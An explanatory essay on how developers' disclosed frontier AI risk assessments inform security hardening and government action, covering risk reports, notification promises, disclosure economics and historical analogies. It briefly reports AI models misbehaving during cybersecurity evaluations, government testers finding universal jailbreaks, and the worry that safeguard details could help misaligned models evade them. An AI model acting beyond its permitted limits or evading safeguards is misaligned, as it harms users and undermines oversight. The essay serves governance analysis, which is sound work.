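# How disclosed assessments of frontier AI risk affect what governments and the public do

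## What a disclosed risk assessment is and who can act on it

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, build these models and test them for abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into computer networks. A disclosed risk assessment is a developer's or outside evaluator's judgement of how dangerous such a model is, shared with the public or a government. Outsiders depend on these judgements because the developer holds most of the evidence. It has the model before anyone else and knows best how its staff use the model and what protects it.

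Anthropic published the first company policy on severe AI risks in September 2023, using an idea from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish such policies, and four more joined them later. By December 2025 twelve companies had published one, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

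Assessments reach outsiders mostly through three kinds of document. A developer publishes a system card with a model to report tests of its capabilities and safety. In a Risk Report, Anthropic assesses the overall risk from its models after safeguards. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic publishes one every three to six months, regardless of what it releases in between. In an external review, an outside organisation publishes its judgement of a developer's assessment, drawing on some non-public material.

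### Four kinds of statement

People often confuse four kinds of statement about a model's danger.

A *capability result* is a finding about what a model can do in a test. It depends on how hard the testers tried to draw out the ability. In a passage that METR reproduced, OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what the model could do in use. A *threshold declaration* is a developer's statement that a model has or has not reached a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which the developer's policy calls for stronger safeguards. A *judgement of overall risk* is an estimate of the danger that remains, given both the model's abilities and the safeguards. An *incident report* describes something that has already happened, such as a model acting outside its permitted limits or a safeguard failing.

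What a threshold declaration means depends heavily on how the developer defines the threshold, and the developer can change that definition without any change in its models. Anthropic counts its threshold for automated AI research as met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if progress in AI capabilities doubles its pace, plausibly because of automation. Doubling means making as much progress in one year as the old pace would bring in two. If the old pace multiplied the effective scale of AI systems by 9 each year, the doubled pace would multiply it by 81 (9 × 9). In July 2026 the company added that the threshold would not be crossed if AI tools were speeding research up dramatically while other factors slowed it by as much.

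Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, from June 2026, shows how much the four can differ. Anthropic called it the most capable model it had ever trained and released the same underlying model in two forms. Fable 5, for general use, had extra safeguards that block high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5, with the relevant safeguards lifted, went to a small number of trusted partners. When Fable 5's filters detect a cybersecurity task, an older model, Opus 4.8, takes over. Anthropic therefore reported that Fable 5 performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on such tasks, which means that general users and trusted partners had quite different cyber abilities available to them.

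The company still judged the overall alignment risk, the risk that a model acts harmfully of its own accord, to be "very low". Anthropic later stated that Claude Opus 5, which it rated comparable to Mythos 5 at AI research, did not cross the threshold for automated research. After disclosures that its models had misbehaved during cybersecurity evaluations, the company raised the alignment risk from "very low" to "low" in its August 2026 Risk Report. In the system card for the successor models, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic attributed the change to increased uncertainty after those incidents. The change was not based on a new test score. A reader who took "most capable" to mean "most dangerous", or "threshold not crossed" to mean "safe", would have misread the company's assessment at each stage.

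### When an assessment is accurate

An assessment is accurate if the risk level it states matches the evidence, it omits nothing material, and it arrives in time for someone to use it.

Outsiders have trouble checking whether a stated risk level matches the evidence because the levels are mostly words. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published policies of twelve companies against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. All twelve scored below 25 percent on defining, in terms others could verify, how much risk they would tolerate. The policies used words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without attaching measurable conditions. A verbal level can also stay the same when the risk changes. For example, Anthropic judged the overall risk from an earlier model, Mythos Preview, to be "very low,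 but higher than for previous models".

The developer does not always know the right level of risk either. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) determined that its model Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for AI research, but added that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. A developer is in a grey zone when it can neither show that risk is low nor convince others that it is high. An accurate statement in this zone has to convey the uncertainty as well as the level of risk.

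A disclosure can be incomplete without any intent to mislead. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (rud.is, 2026), a security blogger's reading of the company's report, Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in one of its classifiers, the filters that screen what users ask and what models answer. The company had not noticed the gap earlier, and it revised its past judgement on known chemical and biological weapons for the worse. Its previous statement may have been sincere, but it left out a material fact, and the correction came too late for anyone who had relied on the safeguard in the meantime.

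Anthropic may redact its public Risk Reports for legal, commercial, privacy or safety reasons, but has committed to disclosing that each redaction exists. It must obtain an external review only if the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body outside the company's board, asks for one, or if a report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and the redactions would prevent readers from judging the company's conclusions. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by policy experts at the Centre for the Governance of AI, welcomes the added transparency and notes that the reports still rely largely on self-reporting.

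How early a disclosure must come depends on the decision it informs. A team that must repair vulnerable software needs to hear within days, while a legislature can use a report that is several months old. Timely disclosure is harder to get for models that a company uses internally before any release, because outsiders may not know the models exist. Anthropic allows itself 30 days to publish an analysis after determining that such a model could pose significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed in public.

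### Absolute and marginal risk

Absolute risk is the risk a model poses after safeguards, regardless of what other models exist. Marginal risk is the risk it adds to what other available models already pose. The two can differ widely. Suppose the yearly chance of a large AI-assisted attack is 4 percent with the models already on the market, and rises to 4.1 percent when a company releases another model of equal ability. The new model's marginal risk is 0.1 percentage points, but its absolute risk is about 4 percent, because attackers could get nearly all the same help from it if the other models disappeared.

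An official who can only block this one release learns from the marginal figure that blocking it would achieve little. A legislature that can set rules for every developer needs the absolute figure, because its rules could affect the whole 4 percent. Small increases can also accumulate: if ten companies each add a tenth of a point, the danger grows by a full point, although no single release looked important. Stelling and colleagues raise a similar worry that standards could weaken across the industry over time because several companies measure their risk against that of competitors. In the third version of its policy, Google DeepMind began to allow such a comparison as a reason to deploy a model.

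Anthropic argues that it should take other developers into account because, if one company paused while less careful ones continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Its Risk Reports must still acknowledge significant absolute risk, even where the company's own contribution is small. If Anthropic finds the industry-wide risk high and justifies going ahead partly on the grounds that it adds little to that risk, it must also explain how its models compare with competitors' and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

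Such comparisons can also use a fixed baseline. OpenAI's threshold for biological and chemical weapons, as METR quotes it, compares the help a model gives a novice with the tools available in 2021, so a model can't fall below the threshold merely because rival models have become dangerous too.

### Who receives assessments, and by what route

An assessment changes nothing until it reaches someone with a decision to make, and the recipients control very different things.

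| Recipient | What it can decide |
|---|---|
| Company executives, board and staff | Whether to train, release, restrict or delay a model; staff can object internally |
| Security teams, at the developer and elsewhere | Which systems to repair, isolate or monitor, and how soon |
| Regulators and security agencies | Whether to test further, investigate or use existing legal powers |
| Legislators | Whether to create new duties and powers, and with what budget |
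| The public | How to vote, what to buy and which causes to support |

Security hardening and government intervention are the two kinds of response that matter most for judging whether disclosure works. Security hardening makes models, company systems or other software harder to steal, misuse or attack. Government intervention is an official act that changes what a developer may or must do, which excludes statements, meetings and inquiries.

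People inside the company who can read an assessment do not always control the decision. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, approve each Risk Report and make the final decision on whether to proceed. The board and the Trust usually receive the report afterwards, and must explicitly approve going ahead only when a marginal argument plays a major role in that decision. At least 200 employees see the unredacted version, so many people would have to stay silent for a serious omission to remain hidden.

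*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) was an early plan for sharing such information more widely. At the time, an executive order by President Biden required reports to the US government on models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Under the plan, only governments would receive commercially sensitive details of how companies build and deploy models. Assessments of risk, incidents and safeguards would also go to independent experts and to other developers that contributed information themselves.

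Kolt and colleagues expected disclosure to widen awareness of risks, improve safety practice in the industry, and let regulators see what they were regulating. They said a government recipient would need secure systems, technical competence, independence, and the legal authority and resources to respond, and they conceded that governments would have to build up this combination. They were proposing a design, though, and they assumed rather than showed that better-informed officials make better decisions.

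The routes in use today differ in who learns what. Anyone can read a *public report*, including competitors and attackers, so it tends to omit operational detail. It can also create common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows a fact, knows that the others know it, and so on. A *private notice* to a government can contain more detail, but an official who receives one cannot tell from it what other governments or companies know.

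*Testing by a government institute* gives officials evidence of their own. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic and OpenAI gave the British and American AI institutes access to non-public versions of their safety filters. Government testers found ways around the filters, including universal jailbreaks, which bypass a model's safeguards on almost any request. The companies then used the findings to strengthen the filters, without a regulator having to order it.

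*Statutory filing* is disclosure required by law. California's Senate Bill 53, for example, requires large developers to send a state office regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. Charnock and colleagues point out that neither that law nor the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI specifies which facts about internal use a developer must disclose. They recommend that developers publish short summaries and give the sensitive detail to regulators and trusted outside parties.

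Companies also warn each other. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have signed an agreement through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern. A July 2025 comparison of seven companies by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, found the details of the agreement's use unclear.

### Voluntary promises to notify governments

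Where no law requires disclosure, a government learns privately about a dangerous model only if the developer chooses to tell it. Of the seven companies the Future of Life Institute reviewed, it listed a promise to do so for only two, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Stelling and colleagues scored all twelve policies on how firmly each company commits to sharing information with other developers and governments. Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 received 90 percent, Amazon 75, Google DeepMind 50 and OpenAI 10. Half of the twelve scored 25 percent or less. The low-scoring companies typically wrote that they "may" or "aim to" share information, or mentioned outside bodies only as sources of advice.

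The exact wording of these commitments, which METR collected, shows how much discretion their conditions leave. Anthropic's policy of May 2025 said the company "will" notify a relevant part of the US government if a model required stronger protections than its ASL-2 Standard, a baseline set of safeguards. That notice was due even if the stronger protections were already working. Google DeepMind "aims" to share information if a model reaches one of its thresholds and also poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety, and only where sharing would help the development of safe AI. The company itself judges whether each condition holds. Because its policy considers the risk that remains after safeguards, it doesn't call for a report when the company is confident that its safeguards are sufficient.

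xAI's promise concerns a different situation, an imminent threat of a significantly harmful event. In February 2025 it committed to notify law enforcement "immediately". By August, as Stelling and colleagues recorded, it had changed this to "may notify", and it added that it would first determine whether notice was warranted.

These scores measure what companies have written down. A company may brief officials regularly without having promised to, or may break a firm promise. The texts also change quickly. Anthropic's 90 percent rests partly on its promise to notify the US government, but version 3.4 of its policy, in force since July 8, 2026, no longer contains that promise. The old trigger for notification may have become obsolete, since the company now maintains the stricter ASL-3 protections routinely, but it did not write a new one. The remaining commitment is narrower. If a model could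 stand in for the rare experts needed to develop novel chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic will identify the most worrying routes to such weapons and share with policymakers its recommendations for detecting and countering them.

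## Why an accurate shared picture of risk improves decisions, in theory

Disclosure plans such as the one by Kolt and colleagues assume that people who know more about a model's danger will make better decisions about it. Two arguments support this assumption. The first is about a single decision-maker choosing how much to spend on protection. The second is about laws, joint standards and shared security spending, which need several parties to act together. Each argument holds only under conditions that disclosures about frontier AI may not meet.

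### The value of information

The argument for a single decision-maker has four premises:

1. The best action depends on how high the risk is.
2. Without a report, the decision-maker must pick one action to cover every level of risk that seems possible.
3. An accurate report shows the true level while there is still time to choose.
4. The decision-maker believes the report and acts on it.

If all four hold, the decision-maker can fit the action to the risk, and on average does at least as well as before.

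Suppose, as an invented example, that a catastrophe would cost 1,000 and that its probability is either 1 percent or 10 percent, with each equally likely. Security hardening costs 30 and removes 80 percent of the risk. If the probability is *p*, hardening avoids an expected loss of 0.8 × *p* × 1,000, or 800*p*. This exceeds the cost of hardening when *p* is above 3.75 percent.

| True probability | Expected cost without hardening | Expected cost with hardening |
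|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 10 | 30 + 2 = 32 |
| 10 percent | 100 | 30 + 20 = 50 |

With no report, the decision-maker faces an average probability of 5.5 percent, which is above 3.75 percent, so the best policy is always to harden, at an expected cost of 41 (the average of 32 and 50). With an accurate report, the decision-maker hardens only when the risk is high, and the expected cost falls to 30 (the average of 10 and 50), so the report is worth 11.

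All of that gain comes from skipping hardening when it isn't needed, so an accurate report doesn't always lead to more protection. If hardening cost 50, it would be worthwhile only if the risk were above 6.25 percent. Without a report, a decision-maker would never harden, and the expected cost would be 55. An accurate report would lead them to harden in the dangerous case, reducing the expected cost to 40. If hardening cost only 5, it would be worthwhile even at a 1 percent risk, so the report would change no decision and have no value.

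An inaccurate report can be worse than no report. If hardening again costs 30 and the report always rates the risk as low, a decision-maker who believes it never hardens. The expected cost is then 55, which is 14 more than with no report. If the report instead wrongly rates only a share *q* of the high-risk cases as low, each error raises the cost of that case from 50 to 100. Half of all cases are high-risk, so the expected cost is 30 + 25*q*, which exceeds the no-report cost of 41 once *q* exceeds 0.44.

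A reader who knows *q* can avoid that loss. The report's rating is "low" in every low-risk case and in a share *q* of the high-risk ones, so the average probability when the rating is "low" is (1 + 10*q*) / (1 + *q*) percent. This also exceeds 3.75 percent once *q* is above 0.44. If *q* is 0.6, the average is about 4.4 percent, so an informed reader hardens anyway, at a cost of 41, compared with 45 for a reader who trusts the report. A report too unreliable to help therefore harms only the people who trust it too much. Readers of AI risk assessments can seldom work out how much to trust them, because catastrophes are rare and there are few outcomes to check past reports against.

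False alarms do less harm than missed warnings in this example. If the report says "high" in a share *r* of the low-risk cases, the expected cost is 30 + 11*r*, which never exceeds 41. If hardening costs 50 instead, missed warnings never raise the expected cost above that of having no report, but false alarms do once *r* exceeds about 0.71. Which error does more harm depends on what the decision-maker would have done without the report.

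The example so far assumes that the report does not change the danger, but publication can increase it. Kolt and colleagues warn that malicious actors could intercept and use what developers report. Charnock and colleagues add that details of safeguards could help adversaries, or misaligned models, evade them. Suppose publication raises the probability in the high-risk case above its original 10 percent. If hardening still removes 80 percent of the total, the probability must reach 21 percent before the increase cancels the report's benefit. If hardening comes too late to stop the additional attacks, an increase to 12.2 percent is enough. This favours telling the people who can fix a weakness before telling the public. It is a much weaker reason for withholding the overall level of risk, since an attacker would learn little from it about how to proceed.

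### Why private knowledge may not be enough

A company can know the risk exactly and still have no financial reason to reduce it. Suppose it must pay the full 30 for hardening but would bear only a fifth of the loss from a catastrophe. Even when the probability is 10 percent, hardening reduces the company's expected loss by only 16, so it won't harden, although doing so would reduce everyone's combined expected loss by 80. Someone else has to compel the company to harden, pay it to do so or share the expense.

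Acting on a shared risk usually takes several parties. A law needs a majority in a legislature. A joint safety standard raises costs for the companies that follow it, so each wants its competitors to follow it too. A shared defence may fail if only some of those exposed pay for it. In each case, a party will do its part only if it expects enough of the others to do theirs. That depends on whether it thinks they see the danger and expect cooperation in return. Even if every party has received a private warning, each may still be unsure what the others believe and expect. A credible public assessment can remove that doubt by making the danger common knowledge.

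In a second invented example, two companies could each spend 20 on a shared defence that saves each of them 50, but only if both pay. Both have received a confidential warning, and each thinks there is a 30 percent chance that the other has received one. The expected benefit of paying is therefore at most 15 (30 percent of 50), which is less than 20, so neither pays, although both know of the danger. If the warning were public, each could expect the other to know of the danger too, and each would gain a net 30 if both paid. Neither would need to be certain of the other, because paying is worthwhile if the chance that the other pays is above 40 percent.

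Common knowledge of the danger doesn't guarantee that the two companies will act. If each expects the other to hold back for some other reason, neither will pay. And if one company's payment protected both, each would prefer to let the other pay, however much they knew. They would then need a binding rule, but a legislator who has read a secret assessment can't use it to justify an expensive law to voters or colleagues who haven't. This argument doesn't apply where a single regulator already has the power to order a fix, because that regulator can act on a private notice.

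Disclosure can itself require coordination. Kolt and colleagues expect developers to hesitate to report risks unless competitors accept the same exposure. They suggest that companies commit together in advance and pay a deposit, to be returned in stages as the companies take part in good faith.

Public reports can also influence a company's rivals. According to Charnock and colleagues, a company that revealed a large shift of computing power towards its internal models could push competitors to speed up their own automated research. Their remedy is to publish summaries and keep the details confidential. On the common-knowledge argument, this has a drawback, because confidential information can't be used to persuade a legislature or reassure a rival.

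Publicity might also have the opposite effect on competition. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, requested by Governor Gavin Newsom, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) expect a "race to the top" when companies disclose their safety measures and outsiders verify them, because any company that falls short becomes visible. Both effects are predictions about how competitors will react, and they concern partly different facts. Rivals who learn that a dangerous ability exists, or that models are accelerating research, can see what they could achieve, while news of a weak safeguard gives them much less to imitate.

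### What a developer's silence reveals

A well-known result in economics suggests that companies will disclose even when no law requires it, because people take silence as a sign of bad news. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version in 1981. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010), a review of this research, explains that the best firm discloses first to set itself apart, the second best then has the same incentive, and so on until only the worst is silent.

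Suppose five AI developers have models that carry risks of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 percent, and readers know these figures but not which belongs to whom. If nobody publishes, readers assume the average of 3 percent for each. The developers at 1 and 2 percent therefore gain by publishing proof of their figures. Once they do, the average among the silent developers rises to 4 percent, so the developer at 3 percent publishes, and then the one at 4. Readers can now tell that the last silent developer has the 5 percent model. Economists call this process unravelling.

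Unravelling happens only if readers can verify what developers disclose. *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (Milgrom, 2008), a survey of such models, describes them as games in which sellers give buyers verifiable information to influence them. If readers can't check a claim, a developer with a 5 percent risk can announce 1 percent as easily as a developer whose risk really is 1 percent. Honest developers then can't set themselves apart by disclosing, and readers learn little from whether a developer discloses or what it says.

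Trade secrets make this problem hard to remove. The evidence that would prove a claim may also reveal how a company trains its models or where it uses them internally. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, accept that many such details should stay confidential, and argue that public transparency alone therefore can't establish well-founded trust. They want independent auditors to examine the confidential material and publish their conclusions. They propose four levels of assurance, and the best current practice reaches the first. An auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the fourth level, and they judge the top two levels not yet feasible.

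Auditors also have their own interests. Dranove and Jin describe how companies that issue bonds choose and pay the agencies that rate those bonds, which may tempt the agencies to be generous. Car owners likewise give more business to emissions inspectors known for easy passes. Some local authorities send anonymous testers to catch these inspectors.

Brundage and colleagues propose protections, including mandatory disclosure of financial ties and standard contracts that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor. But research that Dranove and Jin cite suggests that disclosing a conflict of interest can backfire, because consumers discount the advice too little and advisers feel freer to exaggerate.

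The reasoning also fails when outsiders don't know how much the developer knows. An earlier version of *Certification Design with Common Values* summarises a 1985 result by the economist Ronald Dye, who showed that if some sellers don't know their own product's quality, sellers with bad news can stay silent and pass for uninformed ones.

Suppose half of all developers have tested their models, and every model is equally likely to carry a risk of 1 or 10 percent. Developers that find a 1 percent risk publish the result, and those that find a 10 percent risk stay silent. Two-thirds of the silent developers are then untested, with an average risk of 5.5 percent, and the other third know their risk is 10 percent. Readers who reason perfectly will estimate a silent developer's risk at 7 percent, so a developer that knows its risk is 10 percent looks safer than it is. If only one developer in ten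 has tested, the estimate falls to about 5.7 percent, and readers learn almost nothing from a developer's silence.

More testing would help, but the people who sell the tests may not want everyone to take them. *Certification Design with Common Values* (Asseyer and Weksler, 2024) models a profit-maximising certifier, which earns the most when only a fraction of sellers learn their quality. This leaves the market partly uninformed. A regulator seeking maximum transparency would choose a less precise test, because more sellers would then obtain certificates and unravelling would resume. If the result carries over to AI, the public could learn more from a modest audit of every developer than from a deep audit of a few.

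Forcing companies to publish their results can also reduce testing. Dranove and Jin note that a drug company might limit its studies of side effects if it had to disclose every finding. Kolt and colleagues see the same danger for AI safety tests. A disclosure law can counter this by requiring companies to run the tests as well as publish the results or, as Kolt and colleagues suggest, by protecting companies from legal liability for what they report.

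The theory also assumes that readers treat silence with suspicion, and many don't. Restaurants have usually not published their hygiene reports until regulation compelled them to, and Dranove and Jin suspect that patients still believe their own hospital is above average. Chen and Jin tested a related effect in a laboratory experiment, reported in *When Public Signals Backfire* (2026). Participants had to guess a sender's private information and also saw a public signal correlated with it. When that signal was favourable, senders disclosed less, and participants who received no disclosure moved their guesses towards the signal. This could leave them less informed than if there had been no public signal. The loss was greatest when the correlation was moderate, strong enough to shift beliefs but too weak to replace disclosure. A good safety record might similarly make an AI developer's silence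 look harmless, though the experiment did not involve AI.

A developer's readers also don't all want the same thing. *Silence is Safest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) discusses non-disclosure by firms that are unsure of their audience's preferences. A dangerous capability may impress investors and alarm regulators, so a developer can't always tell whether its audience will see the announcement as good news.

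Dranove and Jin list problems with disclosure that would remain even if readers understood everything. If companies stay silent only because disclosure is expensive, forcing them to disclose can cost society more than the information is worth. Companies may also improve what they must report and neglect the rest, or game the measure. Some hospitals whose results appeared on public report cards avoided the sickest patients. An AI developer that had to publish only its biology tests would have a similar reason to neglect cybersecurity. These problems are reasons to choose carefully what a law requires, but they are weaker reasons where a single undisclosed fact could lead to a catastrophe.

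Disclosure can also hurt a whole industry at once. A cigarette maker with a less harmful product could in principle have gained by proving it, but customers would have learned from the proof how dangerous all cigarettes were. According to Dranove and Jin, this is why every manufacturer was reluctant to disclose the long-term harm.

### When firms knew more than the public

The tobacco industry shows what this reluctance led to in practice. As Bommasani and colleagues recount, strong evidence that smoking caused lung cancer emerged in the 1950s, and a 1954 American Cancer Society study found a 52 percent higher death rate among smokers. The companies' own research confirmed the harm. In 1954 they paid for public statements that stressed uncertainty, a strategy one executive summed up as "Doubt is our product".

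The US Surgeon General formally linked smoking to lung cancer in 1964. The first regulation came two years later and required a one-line warning on cigarette packs that smoking "may be hazardous". Tobacco companies had lobbied for this wording and against stronger warnings, such as the skull and crossbones that a South Dakota bill would have put on the pack. They shared what they had known only when litigation forced them to. A 1998 settlement with 52 states and territories required them to pay an estimated $200 billion to $240 billion over the first 25 years.

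Energy companies also knew a lot about the danger of their product. In 1968 a report for the American Petroleum Institute, an industry body, warned of melting ice caps and rising seas, and called a 25 percent rise in atmospheric carbon dioxide by 2000 realistic. Of the global warming projections that ExxonMobil's researchers later made, 63 to 83 percent proved accurate, but the company publicly described such projections as speculative. In 1980 the Institute published an optimistic booklet about expanding fossil fuel use, six months after an engineer told its task force that climate change could "bring world economic growth to a halt".

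Bommasani and colleagues conclude that AI companies should disclose their internal risk assessments and that outsiders should verify them. They stress that they are not attributing the motives of tobacco or oil companies to AI developers, many of whom have called for transparency and published safety policies.

The cases support the common-knowledge argument better than the simpler claim that the public lacked facts. Independent researchers had published the main finding on smoking by the mid-1950s, and academic projections of warming agreed with the companies' own. The companies prevented agreement that the matter was settled, which legislators needed before they could impose costs on a powerful industry. An admission from the firms would have been hard to dismiss because it would have gone against their interests. Nobody can say how much sooner governments would have acted after such an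 admission. Bommasani and colleagues chose moments when regulation could have changed the outcome, so their cases can't show how often disclosure makes a difference.

Two of their other examples concern dangers that nobody had hidden. Volvo introduced the modern seat belt in 1959, and the US government required belts in new cars from 1968. Yet in a 1984 poll, 65 percent of Americans still opposed laws that would make people wear them. Researchers had identified serious security weaknesses in the early internet long before 1988, when a graduate student released a program meant to count connected machines. It compromised 5 to 10 percent of them within a day. Officials prosecuted the student, but the weaknesses remained as the network came into commercial use.

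## The theory of when a high stated risk brings government action

Officials can know about a danger for years and do little, as happened with seat belts and early internet security. The people who designed the first AI safety policies hoped governments would act faster if a developer itself admitted that its work had become unsafe.

### What METR expected in 2023

METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) describes a policy in which a company states which dangerous abilities its present safeguards can handle, and when it would have to stop building or releasing more capable models until the safeguards improved. METR saw that careful companies might stop while careless ones went ahead, so it allowed an exception. A developer could continue if it believed that the risks from its competitors were unacceptably high and it had tried everything else, including intensive lobbying for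 regulation. It would then have to tell its employees, its board and state authorities that it was using the exception, that its own work was no longer safe, and that the danger was immediate, not hypothetical. It would also have to keep working with the authorities on limits for every developer, including itself.

An AI company's statement that its technology poses a high risk would be hard for officials to dismiss, like an admission from a tobacco company. METR did not claim that such a statement would be enough to bring government action. It expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient, and it worried about tests that would constantly raise false alarms. *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* predicted that these policies would help bring about effective regulation. It also argued that a sufficiently competent state would regulate immediately, which is a view of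 what states should do, not a forecast.

Anthropic's early promise to warn governments was limited. IAPS's *Responsible Scaling*, which compares company policies with government guidance, noted that Anthropic's policy mentioned contacting governments in only one narrow case, its response to a bad actor scaling dangerously fast. GovAI recounts that the second version widened this exception. Anthropic could lower its safeguards if any competitor was about to pass one of its thresholds without equivalent protection, and would then invest significantly in making the case for regulation to the US government.

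Anthropic had hoped for more than this clause required. If a model became able to help make a biological weapon from start to finish, the company would install safeguards and use its evidence to urge other companies and governments to act. It doubted that one company alone could build adequate safeguards for later thresholds, and hoped the world would clearly see the danger by the time models reached them.

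### The grey zone

Holden Karnofsky helped METR frame the original idea and later led the development of Anthropic's third policy. When Anthropic published that policy in February 2026, it dropped its implied promise to pause if it couldn't keep risk acceptably low. Karnofsky argued at the time that the 2023 plan had wrongly assumed models would one day cross a single line, and that the crossing would come early enough to prevent serious risk and be clear enough to persuade governments.

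Karnofsky instead expected developers to spend a long time in what he called the grey zone, where they cannot show that risk is low and cannot yet convince others that it is high. Anthropic calls this a "zone of ambiguity".

Suppose a developer's policy requires strong safeguards unless the chance that a model is dangerous is below 5 percent, while a legislature wants to be 70 percent sure of the danger before it restricts an industry. If the evidence supports a figure of 30 percent, the developer must apply the safeguards, but the legislature won't restrict the industry. Both positions are reasonable because the developer is deciding whether to take on a moderate burden itself, while the legislature would be imposing a large one on everybody.

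Anthropic had reached this position in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under its ASL-3 Standard, a set of protections against misuse for weapons and against theft by sophisticated non-state attackers. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* said the company had "not yet determined" whether the model needed them. Its policy required the stricter standard if a model had reached a threshold, or if the company could not yet say that the model was sufficiently far below it. Anthropic added that it might remove or adjust the protections if further tests showed that the model had not reached the threshold.

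Anthropic had prepared for this outcome because it expected a growing risk that upcoming models would meet the threshold, according to its longer technical account, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). The decision was a sensible way to manage uncertainty but a weak message to governments. An official would have learned that the company could not rule out a danger, had taken precautions and might later withdraw them, which gave the official little reason to restrict anyone else.

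### Why a large trial did not settle the question

More evidence might have resolved Anthropic's uncertainty. The company supported a trial of whether AI models help beginners in a real laboratory, and the results show why that uncertainty was hard to remove.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked without guidance on five tasks that together model how to build a virus from its known genetic sequence. Half, chosen at random, could use the internet but not AI tools. The other half could use both the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off. Staff judged the results without knowing which group each sample came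 from.

The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 percent), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). This difference could easily be due to chance.

Other results favoured the AI group. It had higher success rates in four of the five tasks, including cell culture, where 68.8 percent succeeded, against 55.3 percent of the internet group. It also did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that the AI group's success rate on a typical task was about 1.4 times the internet group's, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The data therefore fit a modest benefit best, but are also compatible with a small handicap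 or with more than twice the success.

The trial can't show that the risk was low, mainly because so few people in either group finished. The researchers had planned for completion rates of about 19 and 40 percent. At the actual rates, they estimate that the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would be an increase from 6.6 to about 12 percent.

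The participants may also have got less from the models than a determined attacker would. Forty percent of the AI group never uploaded an image for analysis, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. But participants who used the models more did no better at cell culture. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

The trial also cannot show that the risk was high. About 95 percent of the participants with AI failed the core sequence, even though conditions were easier than in a real project. The organisers supplied a working laboratory and materials, simplified some tasks, and let participants do the steps separately instead of as one continuous process.

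A more precise result would still have left out part of what a government needs to know. If a ratio of 1.4 carried over from laboratory tasks to attacks at all, it would raise a yearly attack risk of 0.1 percent to 0.14 percent, or a risk of 2 percent to 2.8 percent. To choose between those figures, an official would need to know how many people want to make such a weapon, what else stops them and how much harm they could do. A trial with willing students can't measure any of this.

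The evidence also went out of date quickly. GPT-5 became available to participants about two weeks before the trial ended in August 2025, and the results appeared the following February. Anthropic concluded that biology results remained ambiguous, partly because more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. A developer can therefore remain uncertain about the risk even as its evidence improves, because each clear result is about a model that people have stopped using.

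### Why Karnofsky opposed an automatic pause

Karnofsky drew two further conclusions from the grey zone, one about how outsiders would see a pause and one about assessors' honesty.

A company that pauses alone while its evidence is ambiguous is asking others to take seriously a danger it can't demonstrate. Karnofsky expected that such a company would look deluded and alarmist in the political climate of early 2026. He also believed that some competitors were not far behind and would treat the pause as an opportunity, perhaps finding it easier to raise money and recruit. Governments would then have seen a warning but no visible disaster, and might take the next warning less seriously.

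Even a developer whose risk estimates are sound can seem to cry wolf. If it pauses whenever it sees a 30 percent chance of serious danger, seven in ten of its pauses will be over models that were not dangerous. Pausing may still be right, because missing the other three could be far worse, but officials who judge the developer by its record will mostly see false alarms. Karnofsky objected to promising a pause in advance, though he did not rule out that a pause might one day be the best way to raise the alarm.

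Attaching the pause to a finding affects honesty because it gives the company a reason to avoid that finding. Under Anthropic's old policy, declaring that a model had passed the next thresholds would have required protection against state-backed attackers. Karnofsky thought the company could not provide this in the time it was likely to have without stopping development, possibly for years, or slowing it about as much. The finding would therefore have badly damaged the company and, in the grey zone, brought the public little benefit. Karnofsky described enormous pressure to conclude that models lacked the relevant abilities, although he did not think the company had made any unreasonable judgements.

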